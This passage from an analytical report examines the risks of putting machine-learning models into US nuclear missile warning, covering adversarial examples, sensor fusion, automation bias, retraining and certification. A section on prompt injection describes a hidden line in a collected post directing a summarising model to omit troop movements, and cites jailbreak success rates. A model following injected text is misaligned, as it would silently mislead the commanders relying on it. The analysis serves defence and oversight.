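NORAD then gave the filler message its own format and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. It also installed a screen that let staff see outgoing messages for the first time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, adds that no warning could now go out unless NORAD's commander released it. The changes dealt with known faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

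These remedies would also help protect a model. Separate test systems would keep simulated attacks out of its live inputs, and message checks would reveal a digit that changed in transit. But message checks, like the signature on a weights file, cannot detect content that was already wrong when it was sent or signed.

### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must both detect an attack, works because the sensors rely on different physics. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, while radars detect radio waves reflected from its body, and few natural events imitate both. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, but the Moon produces no engine heat for a satellite to detect. In 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight as five missile launches, but there were no missiles for a radar to track.

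A warning system has to be sensitive, so it produces many ambiguous readings. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 to discuss sensor readings, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Without a second kind of sensor, officers would have had much less evidence to judge those 78 cases.

Radar, the second sensor, should detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes, but an intercontinental missile takes several minutes longer to come into view. Hays suggests that a detection by the current infrared satellites might be enough by itself to wake the President, but the system still requires dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by two different types of sensor.

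In 1979 and 1980, the false data entered after the sensors, so having two kinds of sensor would not have been enough to expose it. SAC's officers could check for themselves because the satellites and the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles sent data straight to all four main command posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD. If SAC had seen only NORAD's processed picture, its officers would have had to rely on NORAD to discover the mistake.

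### How adversarial examples work

To make an adversarial example, an attacker looks for a small change to the input, δ, that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original input, such as an image, and y is the right answer. The model is f, and L measures its error. The limit ε is the most that the attacker may change any one pixel. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make L larger. A quick way to do this, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, moves every pixel by the full amount in whichever direction raises the error:

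δ = ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Stronger attacks repeat this in many small steps.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of the 4,096 pixels in a small grey image by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results to get z, and reports a missile with probability 1 / (1 + e^−z). For one image, z is 4 and the probability is 0.98. An attacker who changes every pixel by two shades, in whichever direction lowers z, reduces z by 4,096 × 2 × 0.001, or about 8.2, and the probability falls to 0.015. Random changes of two shades mostly cancel out and typically move z by only 0.13, so a model can cope well with ordinary sensor noise and still fail under attack.

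The track classifier from the earlier sections is harder to fool this way because it has only two inputs. With its original weights, it gives a hypersonic glider at 30 km and 2,000 m/s a score of 0.82. At the same altitude, the glider would have to slow by 375 m/s before its score fell to 0.5. Designers worried about adversarial examples therefore have a good reason to give a model a few measured quantities instead of a raw image. However, another program then has to extract those quantities from the image, and an attacker may be able to fool that program.

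Inputs manipulated to fool one model often fool another that does the same task, so an attacker could develop them on its own model and would not always need to steal the target model.

### What the defences cover

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best models classify almost all unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while an undefended model classifies almost none correctly under the same attack.

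Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that larger models and more data would raise the figure slowly, to a limit of about 90%. Human accuracy on the altered images also seemed to level off near 90%, partly because some images no longer looked like the original object, so 100% is not a sensible target on this test. But even at 90%, an attacker who could choose among ten images would usually find one that worked.

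These scores come from trying known attacks, and a better attack can lower them. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee instead. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

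R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and 84% of the votes, R is about 0.5. Engineers have to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so they state the guarantee with a confidence level, often 99.9%.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this method to certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of up to 0.5. A change of that size could shift each of the about 150,000 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by a third of a shade, or shift a single colour value of one pixel by half its range.

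A missile plume may fill only a few pixels in an infrared image taken from high orbit. Anyone who could alter the plume's apparent brightness might change those pixels by much more than the guarantee covers. A certificate also doesn't establish that the original image showed events accurately, so a model could be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the permitted range.

### What an opponent can do to a sensor

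Most of these experiments are digital, meaning that the attacker sets the value of every pixel. In a warning system, that would require access to the data after the sensor has recorded it. Encryption and digital signatures protect that data fairly well, and an intruder who got past them might find it simpler to insert an entire false attack, as the test software did in 1979.

A physical attacker changes an object or its surroundings, which the sensor then records. This is harder than altering the sensor's data directly, because the change has to work from different angles and distances and despite the sensor's noise, but it is possible against ordinary cameras. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misread the sign in about 85% of the video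 frames.

Infrared sensors can be fooled too, at least at short range. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (2021), Zhu and colleagues had people carry a board of warm bulbs in front of a thermal camera. The pedestrian detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by about 34 percentage points. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 15 points, so the pattern of bulbs accounted for a little over half of the effect.

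Adversarial examples would be hard to use against a missile-warning satellite. The satellite may be 36,000 km away. A rocket has to burn a lot of fuel to reach another continent, so its designers cannot freely choose how much heat it gives off. The opponent would also get little feedback, since the United States does not announce how its software classified a foreign missile test. There is no known public test of an adversarial example against a missile-warning model. Hays lists adversarial attacks among the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) but gives no measurements.

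More has been published about deceiving missile defences. *Countermeasures*, a 2000 study by American physicists and engineers, described how an attacker might hide a warhead among balloons that look similar on radar, or cool its surface to make it harder to detect with infrared sensors. An interceptor must pick out the warhead, and these methods make that difficult. They do much less to conceal that an attack is under way, because real missiles carry the balloons.

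Causing a false alarm may be more practical than hiding an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. The launch was not meant to deceive Russia, but a state could cause a similar alarm deliberately by launching a real rocket with a harmless payload. Infrared sensors could detect its hot engine, and radar its solid body. Dual phenomenology can confirm that a rocket exists, but officers still have to work out where it is going and what it carries.

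### How a fusion model can create a shared failure

Suppose a warning system has an infrared channel and a radar channel, and each raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 ambiguous events. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the channels fail independently, both raise a false alarm in the same event with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Engineers now replace the comparison with a single fusion model that reads both channels and gives one answer. The model can be fooled 1 time in 10,000, a tenth as often as either channel. But its answer is no longer checked against a separate one, so false alarms are about 100 times more likely than before. With 78 possibly threatening events a year, as in 1979, the fusion model would report a false attack about once in 128 years, whereas the separate channels would agree on one about once in 12,800 years.

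The calculation depends heavily on the two channels' errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the chance that both channels are wrong rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the separate design loses its advantage. Two models' errors could easily be that correlated if the models learned from the same simulator or started from the same base model.

A good argument for fusion is that it might miss fewer real attacks. If each of two channels misses 1 real attack in 100, a system that requires both to agree will miss about 2 in 100. A fusion model might catch some of these by matching a faint infrared signal to a faint radar track. Hays describes plans for AI that would combine data from many American and allied sensors to detect missiles sooner and reduce false alarms. Engineers could get some of this benefit by adding a fusion model to the separate channels instead of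 replacing them.

The comparison is worse for the fusion model if there is an attacker. The figure of 1 in 10,000 assumes that events arrive at random, but someone who finds an input that fools the model can use it deliberately. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues showed this for self-driving cars by designing the shape of an object in the road so that software combining a camera with a laser scanner failed to detect it. The attack worked more than 90% of the time across several kinds of object. The second sensor did not catch what the first one missed because the attackers optimised one shape against both.

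Several designs would keep the channels separate:

- Each sensor has its own software, written or trained by a separate team on separate data, and a simple fixed rule compares the results.
- Officers see the fusion model's picture next to direct feeds from the sensors, much as SAC saw NORAD's picture next to its own data in 1980.
- The existing rule-based software keeps the job of raising the alarm, and the model only adds comments.

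Sensor inputs do not stay separate when a single network takes in all the raw data, or when the results of two models pass through the same language model on the way to a commander.

### Instructions hidden in intelligence reports

Language models have a weakness specific to them called prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into a document so that a model reading it treats the text as an instruction. Conventional programs usually keep instructions separate from the data they process, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and learns only from training which parts to follow.

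Suppose a language model summarises 200 foreign news reports, social media posts and captured messages for a commander each morning. One of the posts includes a sentence telling the model to leave out troop movements. If the model follows this instruction, the commander gets a fluent summary with important information missing. The attacker didn't need access to a classified computer, only to publish something that analysts were likely to collect.

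In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, warns that language models used outside the nuclear system could still influence assessments that feed into nuclear decisions, sometimes without disclosure. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A commander would then at least know which summaries to check against the original reports.

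Developers have reduced the success rate of prompt injection, but persistent attackers still often succeed. In a demanding set of tests reported in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt against the model succeeded about 5% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. Other leading models at the time did worse. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed, so some test cases evidently resisted everything the attackers tried.

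Defences tend to look better in their developers' own tests than in independent ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The developers' tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

These tests mainly measured whether a model took a forbidden action, such as sending private data to a stranger. Engineers can prevent many such actions by limiting what the model can do. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in 2025, uses ordinary code to control which data may reach which tool, so that hidden instructions cannot redirect the data. But its designers acknowledge that it does not stop an injected instruction from making a summary misleading. A commander's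 assistant with no tools could therefore still do harm, because the commander acts on its summaries.

### The officer as a security check

Official policy relies on people to catch machine errors. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole worked in June 1980 because people correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown told Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but that human safeguards would leave no chance of an irreversible action.

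*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the same incident minute by minute. About three minutes after the first false reading, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but the incident lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the President, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The paper treats this explanation as too generous and suggests that officers kept following their checklists after they had stopped believing the data.

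Both readings are consistent with the record, since nobody came close to launching a weapon. But two of the officers' three clues in 1980 were that the numbers changed erratically and that they differed between command posts. A modern error might not provide those clues, because a model that misread its inputs would probably report the same plausible attack to every command post. The 1979 alarm is a closer parallel because the test scenario was designed to look real, and the direct sensor feeds exposed it.

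Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that fairly low political tensions in November 1979 also helped, because they made officers sceptical from the start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same false alert during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have led to a more dangerous response.

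Experiments suggest that people often follow an automated aid even when better information is in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, although they could see correct readings on the other instruments.

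Trained military crews have made mistakes similar to those of students in a simulator. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as a missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that operators had been trained to trust the software.

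Hays also cites the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. This case is weaker evidence of excessive trust in machines, because the crew misread accurate data. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members, who were expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them. A human check can therefore introduce errors as well as miss them.

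Training can reduce overreliance on AI, though probably not eliminate it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. This supports teaching officers how models fail as well as how to use them.

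The strongest reply to these doubts is that procedures can give a person specific information to check and require them to check it. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data. The same rule could apply to a model's warnings, and commanders could practise it in exercises where the model gives a wrong output with high confidence. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is happening remain separate from those who would respond to it, so that neither group has to do both under pressure.

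An opponent can also target procedures. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. An opponent might cause several obvious false alarms to make officers distrust the model, then attack while they are still looking for the fault. A rule to ignore the model whenever it disagrees with the sensors would help against a false alarm, but could delay the officers' response to a missile that only the model had recognised.

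The independent source must also have had time to detect a real attack. If a model reports an intercontinental missile launch from satellite data, the radars will show nothing for several minutes whether or not the missile exists, so an empty radar screen during those minutes neither confirms nor refutes the report. An officer can look at the raw infrared data, but the model may have misread that same data. For a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, radar might confirm the attack only a few minutes before the first warhead lands.

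## Updating a model after certification

An officer can overrule a model that misreads a sensor, but the model will keep making the same mistake until engineers retrain it. Retraining produces a new weights file, and the earlier tests, proofs and signatures cover only the old one. Certifiers then have to decide how much of their work to repeat.

### Why models need updates

New missiles and new satellites are the most obvious reasons to retrain a missile-warning model. Testers or attackers may also find an input that fools it, or developers may produce a better version.

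Models are also subject to drift, which happens when new data differs from the training data. Suppose new satellites detect a missile sooner after launch, at an altitude of 20 km and a speed of 800 m/s. The track classifier from the earlier sections gives it a score of only 0.02, because it was trained on tracks that began later in the flight. The program therefore ignores the extra warning from the satellites, even though the weights have not changed.

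Drift is common in ordinary applications. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Performance degraded over time in 91% of the model and dataset combinations. None of the datasets resembled missile warning, where drift could be harder to notice. Engineers can check the model's answers against every known space launch, but they have no data from real attacks to show whether it has begun to miss more of them.

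### Why retraining can change unrelated answers

Suppose an adversary fields a glider that flies at 1,500 m/s at 25 km altitude, and the classifier misses it. In a rule-based program, a programmer could add one line that reports anything faster than 1,400 m/s between 20 and 30 km. A reviewer could see from the patch that the program will treat all other objects as before.

Engineers would add examples of the glider to the training data and retrain the learned classifier. Suppose this changes the weight for speed from 0.004 to 0.005, the weight for altitude from 0.05 to 0.02, and b from −8 to −7.

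| Object | Speed (m/s) | Altitude (km) | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, climbing | 2,500 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Airliner | 250 | 11 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| New glider | 1,500 | 25 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Short-range missile at the top of its flight | 900 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The program now reports the glider but no longer reports the short-range missile, a change nobody intended. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can reduce it by keeping enough old examples in the training data. With weights of 0.0055, 0.05 and −8, for instance, the program would report both missiles and still ignore the airliner. But a large network has far more behaviours than anyone can list, so engineers cannot be sure that their old examples cover all of them.

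Commercial models have also changed their behavior between versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. Although a person would have ignored the marks, they would have caused a program expecting plain code to fail.

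Further training can weaken a property that developers want to keep, even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 further on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to about 30%.

An updated model can score better overall and still get cases wrong that the old model got right. If the old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test tracks right and the new one gets 9,700 right, the new model may have corrected 350 mistakes and introduced 150. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan and colleagues, 2021) calls the new mistakes negative flips. Testers can find them only by comparing the two models case by case, and only for cases in the test set.

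Patches to conventional code can also have unexpected effects. In its nuclear software manual, the U.S. Air Force warns that many changes have extended effects and recommends rerunning all the tests that cover critical signals, even after a small update. A programmer can usually trace which functions use a changed line of code, but tracing the effects of a change is harder in a neural network because nearly every weight contributes to nearly every output.

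### What the nuclear rules require for new weights

The lightest form of nuclear verification is regression testing, in which the developer reruns existing tests on updated software. The U.S. Air Force allows it only if the developer has not changed the nuclear code and the Safety Center has independently judged that the update is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The manual counts data files as software, so new weights for the missile's navigation network would change nuclear critical software and require another cross-check analysis, the strictest review. The checkers would have to analyse the network and every component that connects to it.

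The Air Force normally requires an independent technical evaluation of updated test equipment, but it makes an exception when the programme office has changed only constants that set the limits of a test, such as the highest acceptable voltage. A neural network's weights are constants too, but the reasoning behind the exception does not extend to them, because a weight can affect every answer the network gives, while a voltage limit affects one test in an obvious way.

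A model can need a new review even if its weights stay frozen. If a programme office moves nuclear critical software to a different processor, or rebuilds it with changed development tools, the checkers have to examine the effects. Chips for neural networks change quickly, so an old network may need verification again just because nobody makes its processor any more. If the office only rebuilds the program with the same tools, regression testing is enough, provided the developer shows that the critical software is identical to the certified version.

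The programme office also has to deal with the wider certification process. Under the U.S. Air Force's rules for nuclear certification, any change that alters an item's certification status sends it back to the first phase:

1. The programme office describes the change in an impact statement.
2. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sends the statement to the offices responsible for each kind of approval.
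3. If none of them expects an effect, a letter closes the case.
4. Otherwise, the programme office writes a plan and obtains whichever approvals the plan lists.
5. The Air Force releases the change through a technical order and updates its master list of certified items, normally on the last working day of the month.

The office cannot shorten certification by submitting a release with a known safety problem and promising to fix it later, because the Safety Center may reject the release. The Safety Center certifies each release as a whole, so the office should not expect separate approval for the weights.

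### Continuous delivery under Attachment 2

Many software companies use continuous delivery, in which developers release small updates often and rely mainly on automated tests. An attachment that the U.S. Air Force added to the manual in 2022 sets out where nuclear weapon programmes may use this approach. It forbids continuous delivery for software that needs either of the two stricter kinds of verification, because frequent releases would bypass the independent checkers. Other software in a weapon system may qualify under the conditions in the table below, and the right-hand column applies them to a model.

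| Rule for continuously delivered software | What it would mean for a model |
|---|---|
| A separate processor or an enforced memory partition keeps it away from nuclear critical software | The model runs on its own chip or in its own partition |
| Nuclear critical software accepts no data or commands from it | The model can inform people but cannot feed the weapon |
| Nuclear critical software sends it status information over a one-way link, and never on request | The model works with a fixed feed, and a new version that needs another reading requires a change to certified software |
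| It cannot decrypt critical signals | The model never sees the contents of a launch or prearm signal |
| The first release goes through normal certification | The first weights file gets a full review, but later files may not |
| Independent checkers review the design and the release process | The checkers examine how weights reach the processor, but not every new file |
| Automated regression tests run on every release | Each new file triggers tests of interfaces and shared hardware |
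| The Safety Center may order more verification after many small changes | A long series of retrained versions could lead to a new review of the critical software |

These rules suit machine learning because they restrict the model's connections and do not require anyone to understand its weights. A model that predicts when a missile's parts will wear out could receive new weights every month. If someone poisoned an update, the model might give bad maintenance advice, but it would have no route to a critical signal. The navigation network could not use this arrangement because the weapon relies on its output.

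The regression tests check whether an update affects critical signals, but not whether the model gives wrong advice. A monthly update could make the maintenance model much less accurate and still pass. The rules block only electronic messages, so updated weights can still affect the weapon through a technician or officer who acts on the model's advice.

### Authorization to operate

Most other military software needs an authorization to operate, in which an official formally accepts the security risk of running it on a military network. Under the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, a programme sorts its system by sensitivity, chooses and installs security controls, and has an assessor test them before the official decides. The authorization typically lasts up to three years. *Outpaced*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls the process a major barrier to fast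 delivery despite decades of reform.

The process has also encouraged complacency. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*, a Navy official says staff often treated the authorization as an endpoint. A continuous authorization is meant to avoid this. An authorizing official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors software, and the team can then release updates without a new authorization each time.

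In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the old framework. It has five phases, from design to operations, and aims for a "constant ATO posture", in which automated monitoring keeps the authorization up to date. The change was not immediate, and CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still listed the old framework's instruction in November.

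In the DoD CIO's official diagram, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a watch officer handles high risks during operations and can decide to disconnect a system. That makes sense for an office network, but disconnecting a warning model, like island mode, could remove information during an attack.

Continuous monitoring would miss many failures of a model. It can reveal an unpatched library, an unexpected network connection or a changed file. A retrained model that no longer recognises a short-range missile would show none of these signs. A programme could also monitor the model's answers, but somebody would still have to determine the right answers.

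### The 30-day target

In a January 2026 memo setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to make suppliers' latest models available within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. By comparison, Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that GPT-4 took 18 months to reach Microsoft's top-secret government cloud.

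The memo lists authorizations, testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

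Some of the extra speed may come from faster checking. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect in September. The following month, the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a service to speed up security approval for suppliers' software. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the Army's plan to use advanced AI models in the testing. Such tools could quickly find flaws in the code around a model, but they do not make its weights readable.

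The public documents do not show whether any of this applies to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 memo mentions nuclear systems. The diagram of the new construct covers systems connected to the Pentagon's information network, which could include some parts of NC3. The policy chart separately lists a secret instruction on communications security for nuclear command, so at least some additional rules apply. The AI memo went to every combatant command, including STRATCOM, and has a classified annex.

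An authorization to operate would not replace nuclear certification, because it covers a different risk. The waiver board is a greater concern because the Pentagon's surety standards and the Air Force's software manual are policy documents, and a literal reading of the memo might let the board waive parts of them. There is no public evidence that it has done so. An explicit exemption for nuclear systems would remove the doubt without slowing down the office assistants and planning tools that the strategy mostly concerns.

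Staff who support nuclear missions could still receive new commercial models under the 30-day target, since the memo promises models to personnel at all classification levels. If they use a model to prepare assessments for a commander, it could affect nuclear decisions without going through nuclear certification.

### How old a certified model would be

Suppose a developer releases a new version on the first day of every month, and certifiers need nine months to review one. The nine months are only an illustration, because the Air Force does not publish a typical review time. If the certifiers start reviewing version 0 on the day it is released, version 9 will be out by the time they approve it, so the newly fielded model will already be nine releases behind. If they then review version 9, version 0 will stay in service for another nine months and will be 17 releases behind just before version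 9 replaces it.

If a review takes nine months and a new model is released every month, reviewing every release would keep the fielded model nine releases behind and require nine teams working at once. Reviewing only the important releases would be more sensible. A commercial version that writes better code, for example, offers little to a missile-warning centre. The delay matters much more when a release fixes a known weakness, because an attacker may have nine months to exploit that weakness.

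### Freezing a model or updating it

Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, interfere with a supplier or tamper with a file on its way into the network. An update can also introduce faults by accident. A frozen model avoids these risks, and its operators have time to learn how it behaves. But its training data becomes more out of date, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can study it for years.

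A simple calculation shows why neither extreme works well. Suppose each update has a probability q of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. Suppose also that the monthly risk of a serious mistake from drift starts at zero after an update and rises by h every month. If engineers update the model every T months, the average risk per month is roughly:

q/T + hT/2

Suppose each update has a probability q of introducing a fault, and drift raises the monthly risk by h for each month since the last update. Updating every T months then gives an average monthly risk of about q/T + hT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2q/h). With invented values of 2% for q and 0.1 percentage points for h, the best interval is a little over six months, and the risk is about 0.6% a month. Monthly updates would raise it to about 2%, and updates every two years to about 1.3%. Better testing lowers q and makes more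 frequent updates worthwhile. The formula assumes that drift is gradual, so it does not cover a new missile or a newly discovered weakness, which may need an immediate response.

In December 2021, the developers of the Log4j logging library released an emergency fix for a security flaw. Attackers were exploiting the flaw widely within days, and the first fix proved incomplete, so the developers released another that month. An organisation that needed nine months to approve the fix would have had to keep its servers offline or run them with a flaw that attackers already knew how to exploit.

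Fast updates also carry risks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but data files went to everyone at once because the company treated them as routine. The nuclear manual avoids this mistake by counting data files as software.

Freezing is the better default for a model that affects a critical signal. The model's task changes slowly, and the U.S. Air Force can respond to a discovered weakness without installing anything, because it can restrict a certified item from nuclear use at any time and for any reason. The item keeps its certification while restricted, but restricting it works only if the weapon has another way to do the item's job. A warning model has a stronger case for updates because its opponent keeps changing missiles and tactics, but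 engineers should update it to meet specific needs, not to follow a supplier's release schedule.

The software libraries around a model need their own update schedule, separate from that of the weights. If engineers can fix a memory error in the image-reading code without changing the weights, reviewers can concentrate on a traceable code change. Engineers cannot do this if the supplier delivers the code and the weights as one package.

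### Changes approved in advance

When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device that uses machine learning, it can also approve a plan for future changes. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what harm they might cause. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

A plan for a warning model could permit retraining on data from two named satellites, with the same inputs and the same network design. Limits on the model's behaviour would be a better safeguard than limits on individual weights, since weights within reasonable ranges can still produce bad answers. For the track classifier, the plan might require every new version to report any object that is above 100 km and faster than 900 m/s. Both weights are positive, so the lowest possible score for these objects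 is at exactly 100 km and 900 m/s. The old weights give 0.65 there and pass. The retrained weights give 0.38, so an automatic check would reject them before they reached the warning centre.

The check would catch the loss only because somebody had thought to write that requirement. Engineers cannot precisely state many useful properties of models that read raw images, so they would have to rely on a fixed set of test cases. They should keep those cases secret from the people who retrain the model, who might otherwise tune it to pass them.

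### Trial running, staged release and rollback

Engineers can also run the new model beside the old one on the same live inputs and record its outputs without showing them to officers. At 1,000 detections a day, a 90-day trial gives 90,000 comparisons. If the models differ on one detection in 1,000, analysts can check those 90 cases for negative flips. For weapon software, a one-way feed to a separate processor would fit the rules in Attachment 2, because nothing from the trial model would return to the critical software.

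A trial mostly tests the model on ordinary days, so engineers would have to add simulated attacks to the trial model's inputs. They would also have to keep these simulations off the live display to avoid a repeat of the 1979 false alarm.

After the trial, commanders could introduce the new model at one command post while the others kept the old one. A bad update would then affect only that post, and officers would see that something was wrong if its screens differed from those at the other posts. In a real attack, officers could waste time on such a difference, so they would need to know in advance which model takes priority. If equipment also has conventional missions, the U.S. Air Force already permits its release for those missions alone before nuclear certification is complete. A bomber crew could use a new model on such missions and give engineers months of experience with it.

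If the update fails, operators can return to the old weights, which the Air Force has already certified. To do this, they have to keep the old weights file, its software and a suitable processor, and practise the change. The old model may not be able to read data from a new satellite. An attacker could also cause faults until operators restored a version with a known weakness. Engineers can guard against this by withdrawing approval for weak versions and having the computer reject them, but operators may then have no older model to restore and would have to return to the rule-based software.

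## Attack testing and independent review

Running a new model alongside the old one mostly shows how it behaves in normal conditions. To find out how it behaves when someone tries to make it fail, the Pentagon has to have people attack it. It already tests conventional weapon systems this way, using red teams of authorised attackers who imitate an enemy. Public accounts of this work contain little about nuclear systems, but they show how easily the testers got in and how programmes reacted.

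### What testers found in American weapons

The best-known results come from GAO's October 2018 report on weapons then under development. Testers routinely found flaws that could stop a system from carrying out its mission, according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018). HSToday's *GAO*, which summarizes the same report, adds that testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and went largely unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications.

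GAO reported that one test team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and another got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. In one test the intrusion alarm worked, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses that testers had found in an earlier assessment.

Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. GAO thought security was probably worse than the tests suggested, because some programmes had never been tested and the testers did not imitate the full range of threats. In 2021, GAO found that testing had increased, but three of the five contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them.

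GAO has also reviewed the National Nuclear Security Administration, though its findings there do not cover the command system. In 2022, GAO found that the agency had fully implemented only four of six basic cybersecurity practices on its ordinary computers, including those it uses to design weapons (FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*). Officials said that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because they are so old, though weapons that enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more (HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*).

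The Pentagon's independent test office has since lost much of its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviews a reorganisation that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025. He cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number had recovered only to 45 by that September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new weapons.

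Hegseth closed two of the office's directorates. One covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other's work included emerging technologies, so a missile-warning model would probably have fallen under one or both of them. The office has set up new units for cyber and space, which have grown faster than most of its other units. GAO warned that more weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case. The effect of these changes on nuclear command is not public.

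### The yearly assessment of nuclear command

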